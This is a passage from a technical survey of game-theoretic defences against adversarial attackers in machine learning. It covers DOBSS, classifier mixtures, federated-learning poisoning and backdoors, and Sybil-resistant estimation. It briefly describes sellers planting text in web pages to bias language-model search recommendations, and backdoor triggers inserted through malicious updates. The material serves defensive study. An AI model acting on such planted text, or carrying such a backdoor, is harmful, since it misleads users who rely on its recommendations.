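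| Strong type's attack | Mild type's attack | Values of q that lead to this response | Best q among them | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 to 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 1 | None | – | – |

Each case is a linear program, which is easy to solve, but the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of attacker types. Fourteen types with four attacks each give 4¹⁴ combined responses, or about 268 million.

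In *Playing Games for Security*, Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues (2008) introduced DOBSS (Decomposed Optimal Bayesian Stackelberg Solver), a method that avoids listing every combined response. The types do not affect one another, so, as with independent attackers, a combined response is optimal exactly when each type's part is optimal for that type. A program can therefore check the types one at a time.

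Let Rₜᵢⱼ be the learner's payoff and Gₜᵢⱼ the attacker's payoff when type t uses attack j against model i. Let sₜⱼ be 1 if type t chooses attack j and 0 otherwise, and let vₜ be the highest payoff that type t can get. The learner solves

maximise over x, s and v:  Σₜ Σᵢ Σⱼ pₜ Rₜᵢⱼ xᵢ sₜⱼ

subject to:  Σᵢ xᵢ = 1, with every xᵢ ≥ 0

Σⱼ sₜⱼ = 1 for each type t

0 ≤ vₜ − Σᵢ Gₜᵢⱼ xᵢ ≤ (1 − sₜⱼ)M for each type t and attack j,

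where M is a large constant. The last line makes the attacker respond optimally. Its left half keeps vₜ at least as high as the payoff from every attack. Its right half has no effect on attacks that the type does not choose, because M is large, but for the chosen attack it forces the gap to zero. In the example with q = 0.45, attack 1 gives the strong type an error rate of 0.47 and attack 2 gives it 0.42. The program must then set v to 0.47 and select attack 1, since selecting attack 2 would leave a gap of 0.05 where the constraint demands zero. If two attacks tie, the program selects whichever suits the learner, so DOBSS computes the optimistic equilibrium.

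The objective still multiplies two unknowns, xᵢ and sₜⱼ. Paruchuri and colleagues replaced each product with a new variable zₜᵢⱼ and added constraints so that the new variables imply the same mixture for every type. This gives a mixed-integer linear program (a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers), which standard software can solve. It has only mJ yes-or-no variables, so fourteen types with four attacks each need 56.

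Those 56 variables still have 4¹⁴ possible settings, and the problem is NP-hard, so DOBSS can take exponential time in the worst case. In practice, the software discards large groups of settings at once when a bound shows that none of them can beat the best solution found so far.

Paruchuri and colleagues tested DOBSS on a game in which a robot patrols two houses at a time and a robber chooses one house to rob. They created robber types by adding random variation to a base set of payoffs, averaged each result over 20 random games, and stopped any run after 30 minutes.

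| Houses | Most types solved by listing combined responses | DOBSS, 14 types |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 (about 1,000 s) | Under 0.1 s |
| 3 | 7 | Under 10 s |
| 4 | 5 | Within 400 s |

With seven houses, DOBSS ran past the cutoff on almost every game with more than eight types. The team also computed the best Nash equilibrium of the smaller games. It matched the optimal commitment with two or three houses but was almost 8% worse with four, so committing first helped even a leader who already randomised.

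### Where the classifiers come from

DOBSS needs a finite list of models, but a learner could train any of infinitely many. In 2016, Zhou and Kantarcioglu proposed a nested game that produces the list by solving smaller games first. According to Zhou and colleagues, the attackers in this game differ in how aggressively they alter data and in whether they alter only malicious items or also legitimate ones.

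In each lower game, the learner faces only one type of attacker. Kantarcioglu and Xi, in *Adversarial Data Mining for Cyber Security*, use the same bilevel form as Brückner and Scheffer, with the same pessimistic rule for ties. The solutions are generalised linear models, which score an item by a weighted sum of transformed features. These models are the learner's pure strategies in an upper game, where the attackers' pure strategies are alterations of the data. The upper game is a Bayesian Stackelberg game, which DOBSS can solve, and its solution gives the probability with which the learner draws each model to classify an item.

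Zhou and colleagues call the mixture quite effective and attribute this to its randomness, which makes it harder for an attacker to tailor an alteration to the decision boundary. They give no figures for the nested game. In the two-classifier example, mixing A and B did much better than using either alone, which supports the general idea, but the benefit depends on several conditions.

One condition is that the list contains the right models. A model that is ideal against one type may be a poor choice for a mixture. In the earlier example with losses (θ − 1)² and (θ − 3)², the lower games produce θ = 1 and θ = 3. If the two types are equally likely, every mixture of these models has an expected loss of 2, while the single model θ = 2 has an expected loss of 1. An upper game that can only mix the two models cannot produce θ = 2. The learner can avoid this problem by adding models that it trained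 against several types at once.

Mixing also helps only against attacks that work on some of the models but not others. Suppose the strong type discovers a third attack that reduces the accuracy of both A and B to 0.45. The mixture's accuracy against that type falls from 0.56 to 0.45, and no other mixture of A and B does better. A payoff table covers only the attacks the learner thought of, so a mixture that is optimal for the table may do much worse against an attacker who searches for alterations that fool every model in the mixture.

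An attacker can also gain by sending the same item repeatedly. With q = 0.4, an item that A misses and B catches gets through with probability 0.4. If the learner draws a new classifier for each item, an attacker who sends it three times gets it through at least once with probability 1 − 0.6³ = 0.784. The learner could instead draw one classifier and keep it, but an attacker could then probe it to find out which one it is.

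### An experiment with image classifiers

*Mixed Bayesian Stackelberg Strategies for Robust Adversarial Classifiers* (Quadri, 2024) applied the approach to neural networks that classify images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each of four network designs, the learner could use an undefended model or a hardened one, which Quadri had retrained on attacked images. The undefended models classified 94% to 95% of clean images correctly for two of the designs and just under 94% for the other two.

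The attacker altered images by projected gradient descent, a series of small steps that raise the model's loss. A setting k controlled the attack's strength, and in each game the attacker was either a weaker type with a lower k or a stronger type with a higher one. The table gives accuracies in percent, with the lower k first. The range for the mixture appears to reflect different priors.

| Network | k | Undefended, under attack | Hardened | Mixture |
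|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13 | 1, 3 | 53.4, 14.4 | 17.9, 17.0 | 38.1–43.8 |
| MobileNetV2 | 1, 3 | 52.3, 21.7 | 10.5, 10.8 | 43.3–46.4 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 1, 3 | 53.8, 15.1 | 20.8, 20.1 | 39.2–43.1 |
| ResNet-56 | 1, 3 | 54.1, 22.9 | 32.0, 32.3 | 45.8–48.7 |
| VGG13 | 5, 7 | 25.2, 10.2 | 15.7, 17.6 | 36.0–37.6 |
| MobileNetV2 | 5, 7 | 32.4, 16.9 | 10.7, 10.7 | 41.0–42.2 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 5, 7 | 26.0, 10.7 | 20.8, 20.3 | 37.1–38.6 |
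| ResNet-56 | 5, 7 | 33.5, 17.9 | 34.5, 33.7 | 44.7–46.1 |

In the printed results, the undefended models do better at k = 5 than at k = 3, although a higher k should mean a stronger attack. The two sets of results are probably swapped, because Quadri's text gives 25.17% as the undefended VGG13 result for k = 3 and 16.97% as the hardened result for k = 5.

Quadri concludes that the mixture is the best choice for a defender who does not know the attacker's type. The mixture beats the undefended models under the stronger attacks, often by more than 20 percentage points. But under the weakest attack, all four undefended models score 52% to 54%, and no mixture in the same games scores above 49%.

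The hardened models are also very weak, scoring only about 11% to 35% when random guessing would score 10%. Quadri describes what this column measures inconsistently, but treats it as accuracy on clean images in a worked illustration. There, a hardened model correctly classifies 63% of attacked images at k = 1 and 46.92% at k = 5, but only about 17% to 18% of clean ones. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images far less than this. Quadri cites a network that had 89% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after such training, compared with 96% for an ordinary network. A mixture that often draws a model this inaccurate on clean images is not a fair test of mixing.

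The VGG13 results do not show that mixing helped. On attacked images, the hardened model alone scores at least 46.92% against both types, while the mixture scores at most 43.8%. If clean and attacked images count equally, the undefended model alone averages 74% against the weaker type and 54% against the stronger one, again better than the mixture.

The payoffs in Quadri's game may explain this. Each attacker chooses between a selective strategy, whose payoff is the error rate on attacked images, and a universal strategy, whose payoff is that error rate plus the error rate on clean images. An error rate is never negative, so the universal strategy's payoff is always at least as high, and both types will use it whatever the mixture is. The learner's expected payoff is then linear in the mixing probability, so it is highest at one end, where the learner uses a single model. In the game with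 classifiers A and B, mixing helped because each type switched attacks as q changed.

Quadri also varied the prior and found that the mixture's accuracy rose noticeably only once the weaker attacker's probability reached 60%. Similarly, in the game with A and B, the expected accuracy of the best mixture rises by 0.016 for every 0.1 increase in the mild type's probability up to 2/3, and by 0.025 after that.

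The doctoral thesis *Adversarial training for machine learning classifiers against multiple adversaries* (Quadri, 2025) presents the nested Bayesian game as a scalable basis for training against varied threats. It also includes a single-attacker game in which the learner gives more weight to the training images that are easiest to attack. This raised robustness on CIFAR-10 from 64.72% to 66.18% after one pass through the data.

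### Adapting to the attacker during play

In the games so far, the learner fixes its mixture in advance. If the attacker acts repeatedly, its early moves may reveal its type, and the learner can then do better by adjusting the mixture. With classifiers A and B, a learner that identified the type quickly would get close to 0.655 instead of 0.64.

*A First Order Meta Stackelberg Method for Robust Federated Learning* (2023) introduced a form of equilibrium for a learner that doesn't know which type of attacker it faces, and *Meta Stackelberg Game* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) developed it further. In federated learning, many devices train a shared model without handing over their data. In each round, a server sends the current model to some of the devices, each of them returns an update based on its own data, and the server combines the updates. Malicious devices can return updates that make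 the model worse overall, which is called untargeted poisoning, or updates that install a backdoor, which makes the model give an answer the attacker chose whenever an input contains a certain trigger, such as a small pattern in an image.

Li and colleagues define an attack type by the goal, method and settings of every malicious device. They combine all malicious devices into one attacker with a joint objective, so the game has two players even when poisoning and backdoor attacks occur together. The number of types is large, so the training method samples them instead of listing them. For example, ten malicious devices with four possible attacks each would give 4¹⁰ types, or more than a million.

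The learner chooses a policy π, a neural network that looks at the shared model in each round and sets the defences. Let Jₜ(π, φ) be the learner's total reward when type t uses attack policy φ. An ordinary Bayesian Stackelberg equilibrium solves

maximise over π:  Σₜ pₜ Jₜ(π, φₜ), where φₜ is type t's best response to π.

A meta-Stackelberg equilibrium solves

maximise over π:  Σₜ pₜ Jₜ(π + ηgₜ, φₜ), where φₜ is type t's best response to the adjusted policy.

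Here gₜ estimates, from observed play against type t, the change in π that would most quickly raise the reward averaged over the possible courses of play, and η is the size of the adjustment. The learner does not need to be told the type, because the observed play carries information about it. The learner commits to a starting policy and a rule for adjusting it. The best starting policy is one that a small adjustment can turn into a good defence against any of the types.

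The server first trains the policy in a simulation. In the experiments, it had only 100 or 200 real images, which it used to generate more data, and it trained the policy against a range of attacks. To prepare the policy for unknown methods, it also used attackers that reinforcement learning had trained to do as much damage as possible. The server then adjusted the policy during the first 50 rounds of real training on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, or the first 100 rounds on CIFAR-10. The defence failed without this adjustment, and it also failed when the adjustment started from a random policy instead of the pre-trained one.

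Li and colleagues trained a simpler variant only against attacks that do not adapt, then tested it on several attacks and combinations of attacks. They used CIFAR-10 and a network of 100 devices. Each cell below gives the model's accuracy (higher is better) and then the backdoor's success rate (lower is better), both in percent. IPM and LMP are untargeted poisoning attacks, and BFL and DBA are backdoor attacks. FLTrust combines updates using a little trusted data, and NeuroClip is a clipping step after training.

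| Attack | Plain averaging | FLTrust | FLTrust with NeuroClip | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71, 10 | 71, 11 | 71, 11 | 71, 10 |
| BFL | 71, 100 | 71, 100 | 71, 11 | 71, 1 |
| DBA | 70, 78 | 70, 80 | 66, 99 | 67, 28 |
| IPM and BFL | 31, 82 | 69, 100 | 68, 3 | 69, 0.3 |
| LMP and DBA | 11, 18 | 70, 76 | 60, 84 | 69, 21 |

The hand-tuned combination of FLTrust and NeuroClip is nearly as good as the learned policy against IPM and BFL together. Against LMP and DBA together it fails, while the learned policy keeps its accuracy and holds the backdoor to 21%. The learned policy was trained against all four methods in simulation, so these results show that it can recognise and handle combinations of familiar attacks. The team fixed the random seeds, which makes the comparison between defences fairer but doesn't show how much the results would vary between runs.

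The full version, trained against adaptive attackers, also worked against some unfamiliar attacks. It adjusted quickly to LMP without having been trained against it, and did only slightly worse than a version that had. The simpler variant adjusted slowly to an adaptive attacker on MNIST and failed to adjust on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues also proved that the loss of performance against a new attack is limited by how far its behaviour differs from that of the simulated attacks, so the guarantee is weak for an attack unlike any of them.

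Backdoors with unknown triggers were the hardest case. When the server knew the trigger and the target label and could train on the devices' real data, the defence removed the backdoor almost completely. When it had to practise with triggers it invented, the real backdoor still worked nearly half the time at the end of training. The server did better when it tried to reconstruct the trigger and the devices' data during play, which reduced the backdoor's effect by almost 70%.

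To prove that their training method converges, Li and colleagues assume that whatever helps the attacker hurts the learner. This is true of untargeted poisoning, but it fits backdoors badly. Under the BFL attack, plain averaging produced a model as accurate as one trained without an attack, even though the backdoor worked every time. Because this game measures the learner's success only by accuracy, the attacker achieved its goal without hurting the learner.

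## One learner facing attackers who affect one another

When attackers affect one another, a learner cannot work out each attacker's response separately, because each one's best choice depends on what the others do. Sometimes they share the risk of detection. *Strategic Classification with Externalities* (Hossain, Micha and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of students who falsely tell a university that they are top of their class. The university may not notice a few false claims, but it may audit the applications if many come from one school.

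Attackers may also compete for the same audience. Search engines built on language models read several web pages and recommend products from them, so a seller can plant text in its page that makes the model favour its product. *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024) found that a seller gains by doing this, but that when every seller does it, they all get fewer recommendations than if none had. In a similar test with news plugins, Claude 3 Opus responded to competing attacks by recommending only a neutral source, or none at all.

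Attackers who pool resources, by contrast, make each other's attacks cheaper. In Duddu and colleagues' example, two attackers split the cost of querying a model.

### A game with two attackers

Let x be the learner's choice, y = (y₁, …, yₘ) the attackers' choices, and gⱼ(x, y) attacker j's cost in the followers' subgame, which the attackers play after the learner commits to x.

Suppose an email provider chooses how open to be to unknown senders, x, and two spammers choose how much to send, y₁ and y₂. None of these can be negative. Spammer i's cost is

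½yᵢ² + a·y₁y₂ − x·yᵢ.

The first term is the effort of sending, the middle term is the spammers' effect on each other, and the last is the gain from mail that arrives, which grows with the provider's openness. The spammers hurt each other if a is positive, for example because each one's messages help the filter recognise the other's, and help each other if a is negative, as when they share tools.

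Setting the derivative to zero gives spammer 1's best response, y₁ = x − a·y₂, or zero if that is negative. Spammer 2's best response is the same with the subscripts swapped. For a = 0.5, both conditions hold only at y₁ = y₂ = x/1.5. The table gives the equilibria and the provider's damage, y₁² + y₂², for other values of a.

| a | Equilibrium volumes | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2x each | 8x² |
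| 0 | x each | 2x² |
| 0.5 | x/1.5 each | 0.89x² |
| 1 | Any split with y₁ + y₂ = x | 0.5x² to x² |
| 2 | x/3 each | 0.22x² |
| 2 | One sends x, the other nothing | x² |

A provider that treated the spammers as independent would expect damage of 2x². This is more than twice the true damage if a = 0.5 and a quarter of it if a = −0.5. If a is −1 or below, no equilibrium exists for any positive x, because each spammer responds to any increase by the other with an increase at least as large.

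Stronger shared detection doesn't always protect the provider. Raising a from 0.5 to 2 reduces the damage to 0.22x² if the two spammers split the work evenly, but raises it to x² if one of them drops out.

### Strong monotonicity

A learner can avoid the problem of several equilibria if the attackers' costs meet a condition called strong monotonicity. Niu, Wang and Ziani (2025), in *Finding a Multiple Follower Stackelberg Equilibrium*, state it in terms of the attackers' marginal costs,

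V(y) = (∂g₁/∂y₁, …, ∂gₘ/∂yₘ).

The subgame is strongly monotone if there is a number μ > 0 such that, for any two sets of choices y and y′,

(V(y′) − V(y)) · (y′ − y) ≥ μ‖y′ − y‖².

Roughly, each attacker's marginal cost must depend more on its own choice than on the choices of the others.

Strong monotonicity rules out a second equilibrium. Suppose y and y′ are both equilibria. No attacker can gain by moving from y towards y′, so V(y) · (y′ − y) ≥ 0. No attacker can gain by moving back either, so V(y′) · (y − y′) ≥ 0. Adding the two inequalities gives (V(y′) − V(y)) · (y′ − y) ≤ 0. By strong monotonicity, the same quantity is at least μ‖y′ − y‖², so y = y′. Niu and colleagues also assume convex costs and bounded choices, which ensure at least one equilibrium exists.

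In the spam game, V(y) = (y₁ + a·y₂ − x, y₂ + a·y₁ − x). If the two volumes change by d₁ and d₂, the left side of the condition is

d₁² + d₂² + 2a·d₁d₂ ≥ (1 − |a|)(d₁² + d₂²),

so the game is strongly monotone with μ = 1 − |a| whenever a lies between −1 and 1. The condition fails at a = 2. Moving from the equilibrium (x, 0) to the equilibrium (0, x) makes the left side x² + x² − 4x² = −2x², which is negative.

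Strong monotonicity also makes the response stable. If a change in the learner's choice shifts the attackers' marginal costs by some amount, the equilibrium moves by at most 1/μ times that amount. This bound is weak when μ is small. At a = −0.9, μ is 0.1 and each spammer sends 10x, so an error in setting the provider's openness changes each spammer's volume by ten times as much.

Hossain and colleagues reach a single equilibrium by a related route. They assume that any two participants harm each other equally, which makes the subgame a potential game: one function tracks every participant's incentives. In the spam game, this function is

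Φ(y) = ½y₁² + ½y₂² + a·y₁y₂ − x(y₁ + y₂).

When either spammer changes its volume, its own cost and Φ change by the same amount. If Φ is strictly convex, which here requires a to be between −1 and 1, the subgame has only one equilibrium. A standard convex solver can find it by minimising Φ.

Their model of shared detection has one participant for each application. Changing a feature by d has a direct cost of αd². If another participant changes the same feature by e, both bear an added risk proportional to βd²e². An honest applicant has d = 0 and so bears no added risk, however many others cheat. The equilibrium is unique if the shared risk is weaker than the direct cost (β < α). Hossain and colleagues also proved that a classifier trained on enough sample groups will do nearly as well on new groups at equilibrium, even if the number of participants varies. However, the learner must know both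 α and β, and a university or email provider would find it hard to measure how much one cheat raises another's risk.

### Optimistic and pessimistic learners

At a = 2, the provider's best choice depends on which equilibrium it expects the spammers to reach. Suppose openness is worth x to the provider, so its net benefit is x minus the damage. An optimistic provider assumes an even split and maximises x − 2x²/9, which gives x = 2.25. A pessimistic provider assumes that one spammer will do everything and maximises x − x², which gives x = 0.5.

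| Provider | Openness | Net benefit if the spammers split evenly | Net benefit if one sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 2.25 | 1.13 | −2.81 |
| Pessimistic | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.25 |

An optimistic provider that turns out to be wrong would have done better to accept no mail from unknown senders.

No spammer here is indifferent, so optimism cannot be defended on the usual ground that a leader can tip an indifferent follower with a very small change in its strategy. When one spammer sends x, the other would lose 2x through extra detection and gain only x from its first unit of spam, so it strictly prefers to send nothing. All three equilibria exist at every positive x, and the provider cannot remove the bad ones by adjusting its openness. Cheng and colleagues also use the optimistic rule for several attackers, but no attacker's payoff in their game depends on the others' choices.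 The rule is easier to defend there because ties come only from indifference.

The spammers' own incentives also work against the even split. If spammer 1 sends a small amount d more than x/3, spammer 2's best response is to send 2d less than x/3. Spammer 1 then responds by sending 4d more than x/3, and so on until one of them stops. The spammers also earn more in total when only one is active. With x = 1, each gains 1/18 from an even split, while a lone spammer gains ½. The lone spammer could pay the other 0.1 to stay out, and both would be better off than under the even split.

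Assuming that followers will reach the equilibrium best for the leader makes more sense when the leader can coordinate them. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Coordinating Followers to Reach Better Equilibria*, mention wildlife conservation, where a central planner directs a team of defenders. Attackers have no reason to follow a learner's suggestions, so Hossain and colleagues define the best classifier by its loss in the worst equilibrium.

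Pessimism can also hurt the leader. Wang and colleagues proved that if followers settle on one of their equilibria at random, both rules can be arbitrarily worse for the leader than planning for the average. Their proof uses a game with two followers and three leader strategies, where each strategy leaves the followers with three equally likely equilibria. The payoffs below are the leader's, with the example's two free parameters set to 100 and 1.

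| Leader's strategy | Payoffs in the three equilibria | Average | Who chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100, 0, −100 | 0 | An optimist |
| 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | A pessimist |
| 3 | 99, 99, −1 | 65.7 | A leader who plans for the average |

The pessimist gives up an average of 65.7 to avoid a possible loss of 1. In the spam game, the pessimist gives up far less. If the three equilibria are equally likely, the best openness is 0.675, with an expected net benefit of 0.34. The pessimistic provider gets 0.31 and the optimistic one loses 1.5.

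A defender who knows how often attackers have settled on each outcome in the past should therefore use those frequencies. Without that knowledge, pessimism is easier to justify because it guarantees a minimum payoff, but the defender should check how much payoff this sacrifices in other cases. Finding the best commitment is NP-hard in general under either rule.

### Attackers who hold back

Competing attackers who meet repeatedly may have an equilibrium in which none of them attacks. Hu (2025), in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*, models sellers who decide in every round whether to manipulate a search engine's recommendations. A seller may hold back because attacking now would provoke its rival to attack later. Hu finds that restraint is easier to sustain when attacks are expensive and sellers care about the future. However, making attacks less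 likely to succeed can encourage sellers to attack.

A simplified version shows how this can happen. Two sellers share an audience of size 1 equally. If only one seller's attack succeeds, that seller takes the whole audience. If both succeed, the recommendations become so poor that half the audience leaves, and the sellers share the rest. An attack costs 0.03 and succeeds with probability p. Each round is worth two-thirds as much to a seller as the round before it, so all future rounds together are worth twice the present one. Neither seller attacks at first, but if either one does, both attack in every later round.

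The first seller to attack gains 0.5p − 0.03 immediately. In each later round, it earns 0.25p² + 0.03 less than it would have under continued restraint.

| Attack success rate | Immediate gain | Later losses, in present value | Do the sellers hold back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02 | 0.065 | Yes |
| 50% | 0.22 | 0.185 | No |
| 90% | 0.42 | 0.465 | Yes |

When the success rate is 90%, a war between the two sellers would drive away so much of the audience that neither wants to start one. If a defence cuts the rate to 50%, a war would drive away less of the audience, so starting one becomes worthwhile.

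This conclusion depends on which equilibrium the search engine expects. Attacking in every round is also an equilibrium at all three success rates, because a seller whose rival always attacks does better by attacking too. If the sellers are already attacking in every round, cutting the success rate from 90% to 50% helps. The paradox matters mainly to a search engine that has been relying on its sellers' restraint, which is an optimistic assumption. Hu also assumes that each seller can see whether the other has attacked. Real sellers see only signals such as rankings and traffic, which makes restraint harder to maintain.

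### One attacker with many identities

An apparent group of attackers is sometimes one attacker with many accounts. Creating false identities to gain influence over a system is called a Sybil attack. Sybil attacks are a particular danger in distributed training projects that let anyone join and pay volunteers to do part of the work on their own computers, called nodes. Standard defences take a median or similar summary of the nodes' answers, and can fail once dishonest nodes outnumber honest ones.

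*Game of Coding* (Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali, 2024) studies a case with one honest node and any number of dishonest nodes controlled by one adversary. A data collector wants to know a number u, such as the result of a calculation that it lacks the resources to do itself. The honest node reports u plus a random error of at most Δ in either direction. The adversary knows u exactly and can report anything, but it does not know the honest node's error.

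The collector leads by announcing a threshold η of at least 2. It accepts the reports if

highest report − lowest report ≤ ηΔ,

and then uses the midpoint between the highest and lowest as its estimate. Otherwise it rejects everything. The collector wants a high chance of acceptance and a small mean squared error. The adversary wants a large error but also a high chance of acceptance, because nodes earn a reward only if the collector accepts their reports. The collector uses the pessimistic rule for ties.

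According to the theorem, the equilibrium does not depend on the number of dishonest nodes, as long as there is at least one. Adding more does not change the collector's best threshold, the adversary's payoff or the collector's worst-case payoff.

To see why, let u = 0, Δ = 1 and η = 4, and suppose the honest node reports 0.5. If the adversary has one node and reports 4, the range is 3.5, so the collector accepts and estimates 2.25. A second dishonest report of 4 changes nothing. A second report of 0.2 widens the range to 3.8 and lowers the estimate to 2.1, while a second report of −1 widens the range to 5 and leads to rejection. The general proof follows the same steps. Replacing all the dishonest reports with copies of the most extreme one never makes rejection more likely or the error smaller, and a single report has the same effect as several identical ones.

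The result depends on the midpoint rule. If the collector averaged the reports instead, one dishonest report of 4 would give an estimate of 2.25, and nine such reports would give 3.65. With a median, two dishonest nodes would be enough to move the estimate to 4.

Extra identities may still earn the adversary money. The theorem assumes that the adversary's payoff function stays the same as the number of nodes grows and depends only on the error and the chance of acceptance. If the collector pays for each accepted report, an adversary with ten accepted identities earns ten rewards. With more money at stake, the adversary would probably distort its reports less to avoid rejection, but the collector would be paying for nine useless nodes.

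Resistance to false identities does not make the estimate accurate, either. Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali (2026), in a tutorial also titled *Game of Coding*, work through a case where Δ = 1 and the collector's payoff is 25 times the chance of acceptance, minus the mean squared error.

| Threshold η | Chance of acceptance | Mean squared error | Collector's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (strictest) | 0.37 | 2.10 | 7.2 |
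| 6.75 (best) | 0.81 | 10.07 | 10.1 |

At the best threshold, the adversary's report is about 6.1 away from the truth, and the collector's typical error is about 3.2, more than three times the largest error an honest node can make. The collector tolerates this error because it places a high value on getting an answer. With other payoffs, the two sides' interests conflict so much that the collector accepts no reports in equilibrium.

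The number of honest nodes affects the outcome, unlike the number of dishonest ones. The collector doesn't know how many nodes are honest, so it sets its threshold as if only one were, while the adversary knows the number and adjusts its reports accordingly. The tutorial describes one case in which more honest nodes raise the collector's payoff and another in which they lower it.

The original model assumed that the adversary's errors follow the same distribution whatever the true value is. *Game of Coding under Computation-Dependent Adversarial Noise* (Akbari Nodehi and Maddah-Ali, 2026) removed this restriction in a version with several honest nodes and with vectors instead of single numbers. Tailoring the errors to the true value doesn't help the adversary, because acceptance and the size of the error depend only on how far the reports are from the truth. The adversary would do equally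 well by always drawing from the average of its tailored distributions.

These results do not cover several independent adversaries. In the example with η = 6.75, if one adversary reported 6.1 above the truth and another reported 6.1 below it, their reports would be 12.2 apart and the collector would reject everything. Each adversary would want to err on the same side as the other, so their subgame would probably have at least two equilibria, one with both reports above the truth and one with both below.

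Training a model requires many such estimates in a row. In *VISTA* (2026), Akbari Nodehi, Mohajer and colleagues apply the same kind of threshold to gradients, the directions in which training adjusts a model. With a loose threshold, the collector rejects few updates, so training progresses quickly at first but then stalls at a high error. In a test on a simple function with three variables, training with a threshold of 10 started much more slowly than with a threshold of 60 but eventually reached a considerably lower error. The VISTA algorithm starts with a loose threshold and tightens it during training. In this test, it beat every fixed threshold throughout. The team proved that it converges at the same rate as ordinary stochastic gradient descent in the long run, even when most nodes are dishonest.

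The proof assumes that the adversary considers only the current round and that the errors in accepted gradients average to zero. In the one-number game, an adversary that always errs on the same side gets the same mean squared error and chance of acceptance as one that picks a side at random, so for a single estimate the choice matters to neither the adversary nor the collector. Over many rounds of training, however, errors on the same side push the model steadily in one direction, while errors on alternating sides largely cancel. Assuming that errors average to zero is therefore optimistic about how the adversary breaks ties, although the one-round game used the pessimistic rule.

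## Training one model against several simulated attackers

To compute an equilibrium with several attackers, a learner has to know each attacker's costs and how the attackers affect one another. If the model is a neural network, the learner also has to predict how every attacker would respond to any setting of perhaps millions of weights. Practitioners usually take the simpler approach of simulating several attackers, collecting the data each one alters, and retraining one model on all of it.

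### Retraining on saved attacks

Each simulated attacker alters its data in response to an earlier version of the model, and that data stays fixed while the learner retrains. A Stackelberg leader would instead look for the model that does best after the attackers have responded to it. The simulated attackers also usually ignore one another, so the procedure omits effects such as shared detection.

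In the one-feature example, suppose two attackers want the predictions 2 and 3. Against the original model, θ = 1, the first moves x from 1 to 1.5 and the second moves it from 1 to 2. Retraining with equal weight on the clean point and the two altered points gives θ = (1 + 1.5 + 2)/(1 + 1.5² + 2²) ≈ 0.621.

| Model | θ | Average loss on the saved attacks | Average loss after the attackers respond again |
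|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0.417 | 0.417 |
| Retrained once | 0.621 | 0.069 | 0.075 |
| Best commitment | 0.590 | 0.071 | 0.072 |

In this example, one round of retraining achieves nearly all of the possible improvement. The retrained model looks slightly better than the best commitment when tested on the saved attacks, but it is actually slightly worse. If the learner and the attackers keep taking turns, θ settles at 0.596, the Nash equilibrium.

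### Chivukula and Liu's five attackers

Chivukula and Liu (2019), in *Adversarial Deep Learning Models with Multiple Adversaries*, used this procedure on a convolutional neural network, a standard type for images. The network had to tell apart two handwritten digits from MNIST, such as 7 and 9. The attacker leads by choosing a pattern of pixel changes, α, that makes one digit pass for the other, and the learner follows by retraining. The attacker's payoff is

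J(α, w) = 1 + λ · error(w) − cost(α),

where w stands for the network's weights, the error is the share of the targeted digit that the network misses, and the cost is the size of α. The 1 keeps the payoff positive. With λ = 10, the value in most of the tests, an attacker that raises the error from 0.1 to 0.4 gains 3, so it will accept any increase in cost below 3.

The attacker sees the network's error rate but not its structure, so it searches by trial and error. In one version, a genetic algorithm starts with many random patterns, favours those with high payoffs, swaps patches between pairs of patterns and changes some pixels at random. In the other, simulated annealing repeatedly alters a single pattern, keeping every improvement and occasionally accepting a worse pattern, which helps it escape local optima. The learner retrains on the best pattern found so far, and the game ends when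 the attacker's payoff stops rising.

In the genetic version, the attacker tests new patterns on a network that the learner has retrained on an earlier pattern. An attacker acting as leader would instead judge each pattern by how well it worked after the learner had retrained on that pattern. Because each player responds to the other's last move, the method is closer to a search for a Nash equilibrium, and Chivukula and Liu call the result a Nash equilibrium.

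Chivukula and Liu formulate a joint problem in which M attackers choose patterns against the same network, then assume that this problem splits into M separate two-player games. In each game, one attacker plays against a network that retrains only on that attacker's patterns. The learner then pools the M altered copies of the training data and retrains one network on the pool. The attackers have the same payoff function, so they differ mainly in the random choices and settings of their searches.

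The experiments used five independent attackers and eight pairs of digits. The table gives the F1 score averaged over the eight pairs. This score combines missed digits and false alarms, and is 1 for a perfect classifier.

| Search method | Attackers | Original network, clean images | Original network, attacked images | Retrained network, attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic | 1 | 0.894 | 0.585 | 0.920 |
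| Genetic | 5 | 0.895 | 0.647 | 0.883 |
| Annealing | 1 | 0.917 | 0.630 | 0.956 |
| Annealing | 5 | 0.900 | 0.647 | 0.909 |

Chivukula and Liu conclude that the attacks in the multiplayer game are stronger than those in the two-player game. But under both search methods, the original network scores higher on average against five attackers than against one, which suggests the opposite. The test pools the five altered copies, so it measures the average attack, and there is no reason to expect the average of five search runs to be worse for the learner than a single run. An opponent who could pick the most damaging of the five patterns for each image would be stronger.

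The retrained network's scores are weak evidence of how it would perform against future attacks, because the test images, though new, carry the same patterns as the training images, and no attacker responds to the retrained network. If an attacker adds the same pattern to every 7, the network may learn to recognise the pattern instead of the digit. This could explain why retrained networks often do better on attacked images than the original network did on clean ones. Some of the recovery is also possible without a game. Networks trained only on synthetic digits from four image generators averaged 0.71 to 0.76 against the five genetic attackers, compared with 0.647 for the original network.

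A later paper, *Game Theoretical Adversarial Deep Learning with Variational Adversaries* (Chivukula, Yang and colleagues, 2021), returns to a single attacker. The attacker is still the leader, but its gain no longer equals the learner's loss.

### The average attack or the worst one

A learner who pools the attackers' data minimises the average loss across attacks. The main alternative is to minimise the loss under whichever attack is worst. If Lₖ(w) is the loss under attack k, the two objectives are

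average: minimise over w (1/m) Σₖ Lₖ(w)

worst case: minimise over w maxₖ Lₖ(w).

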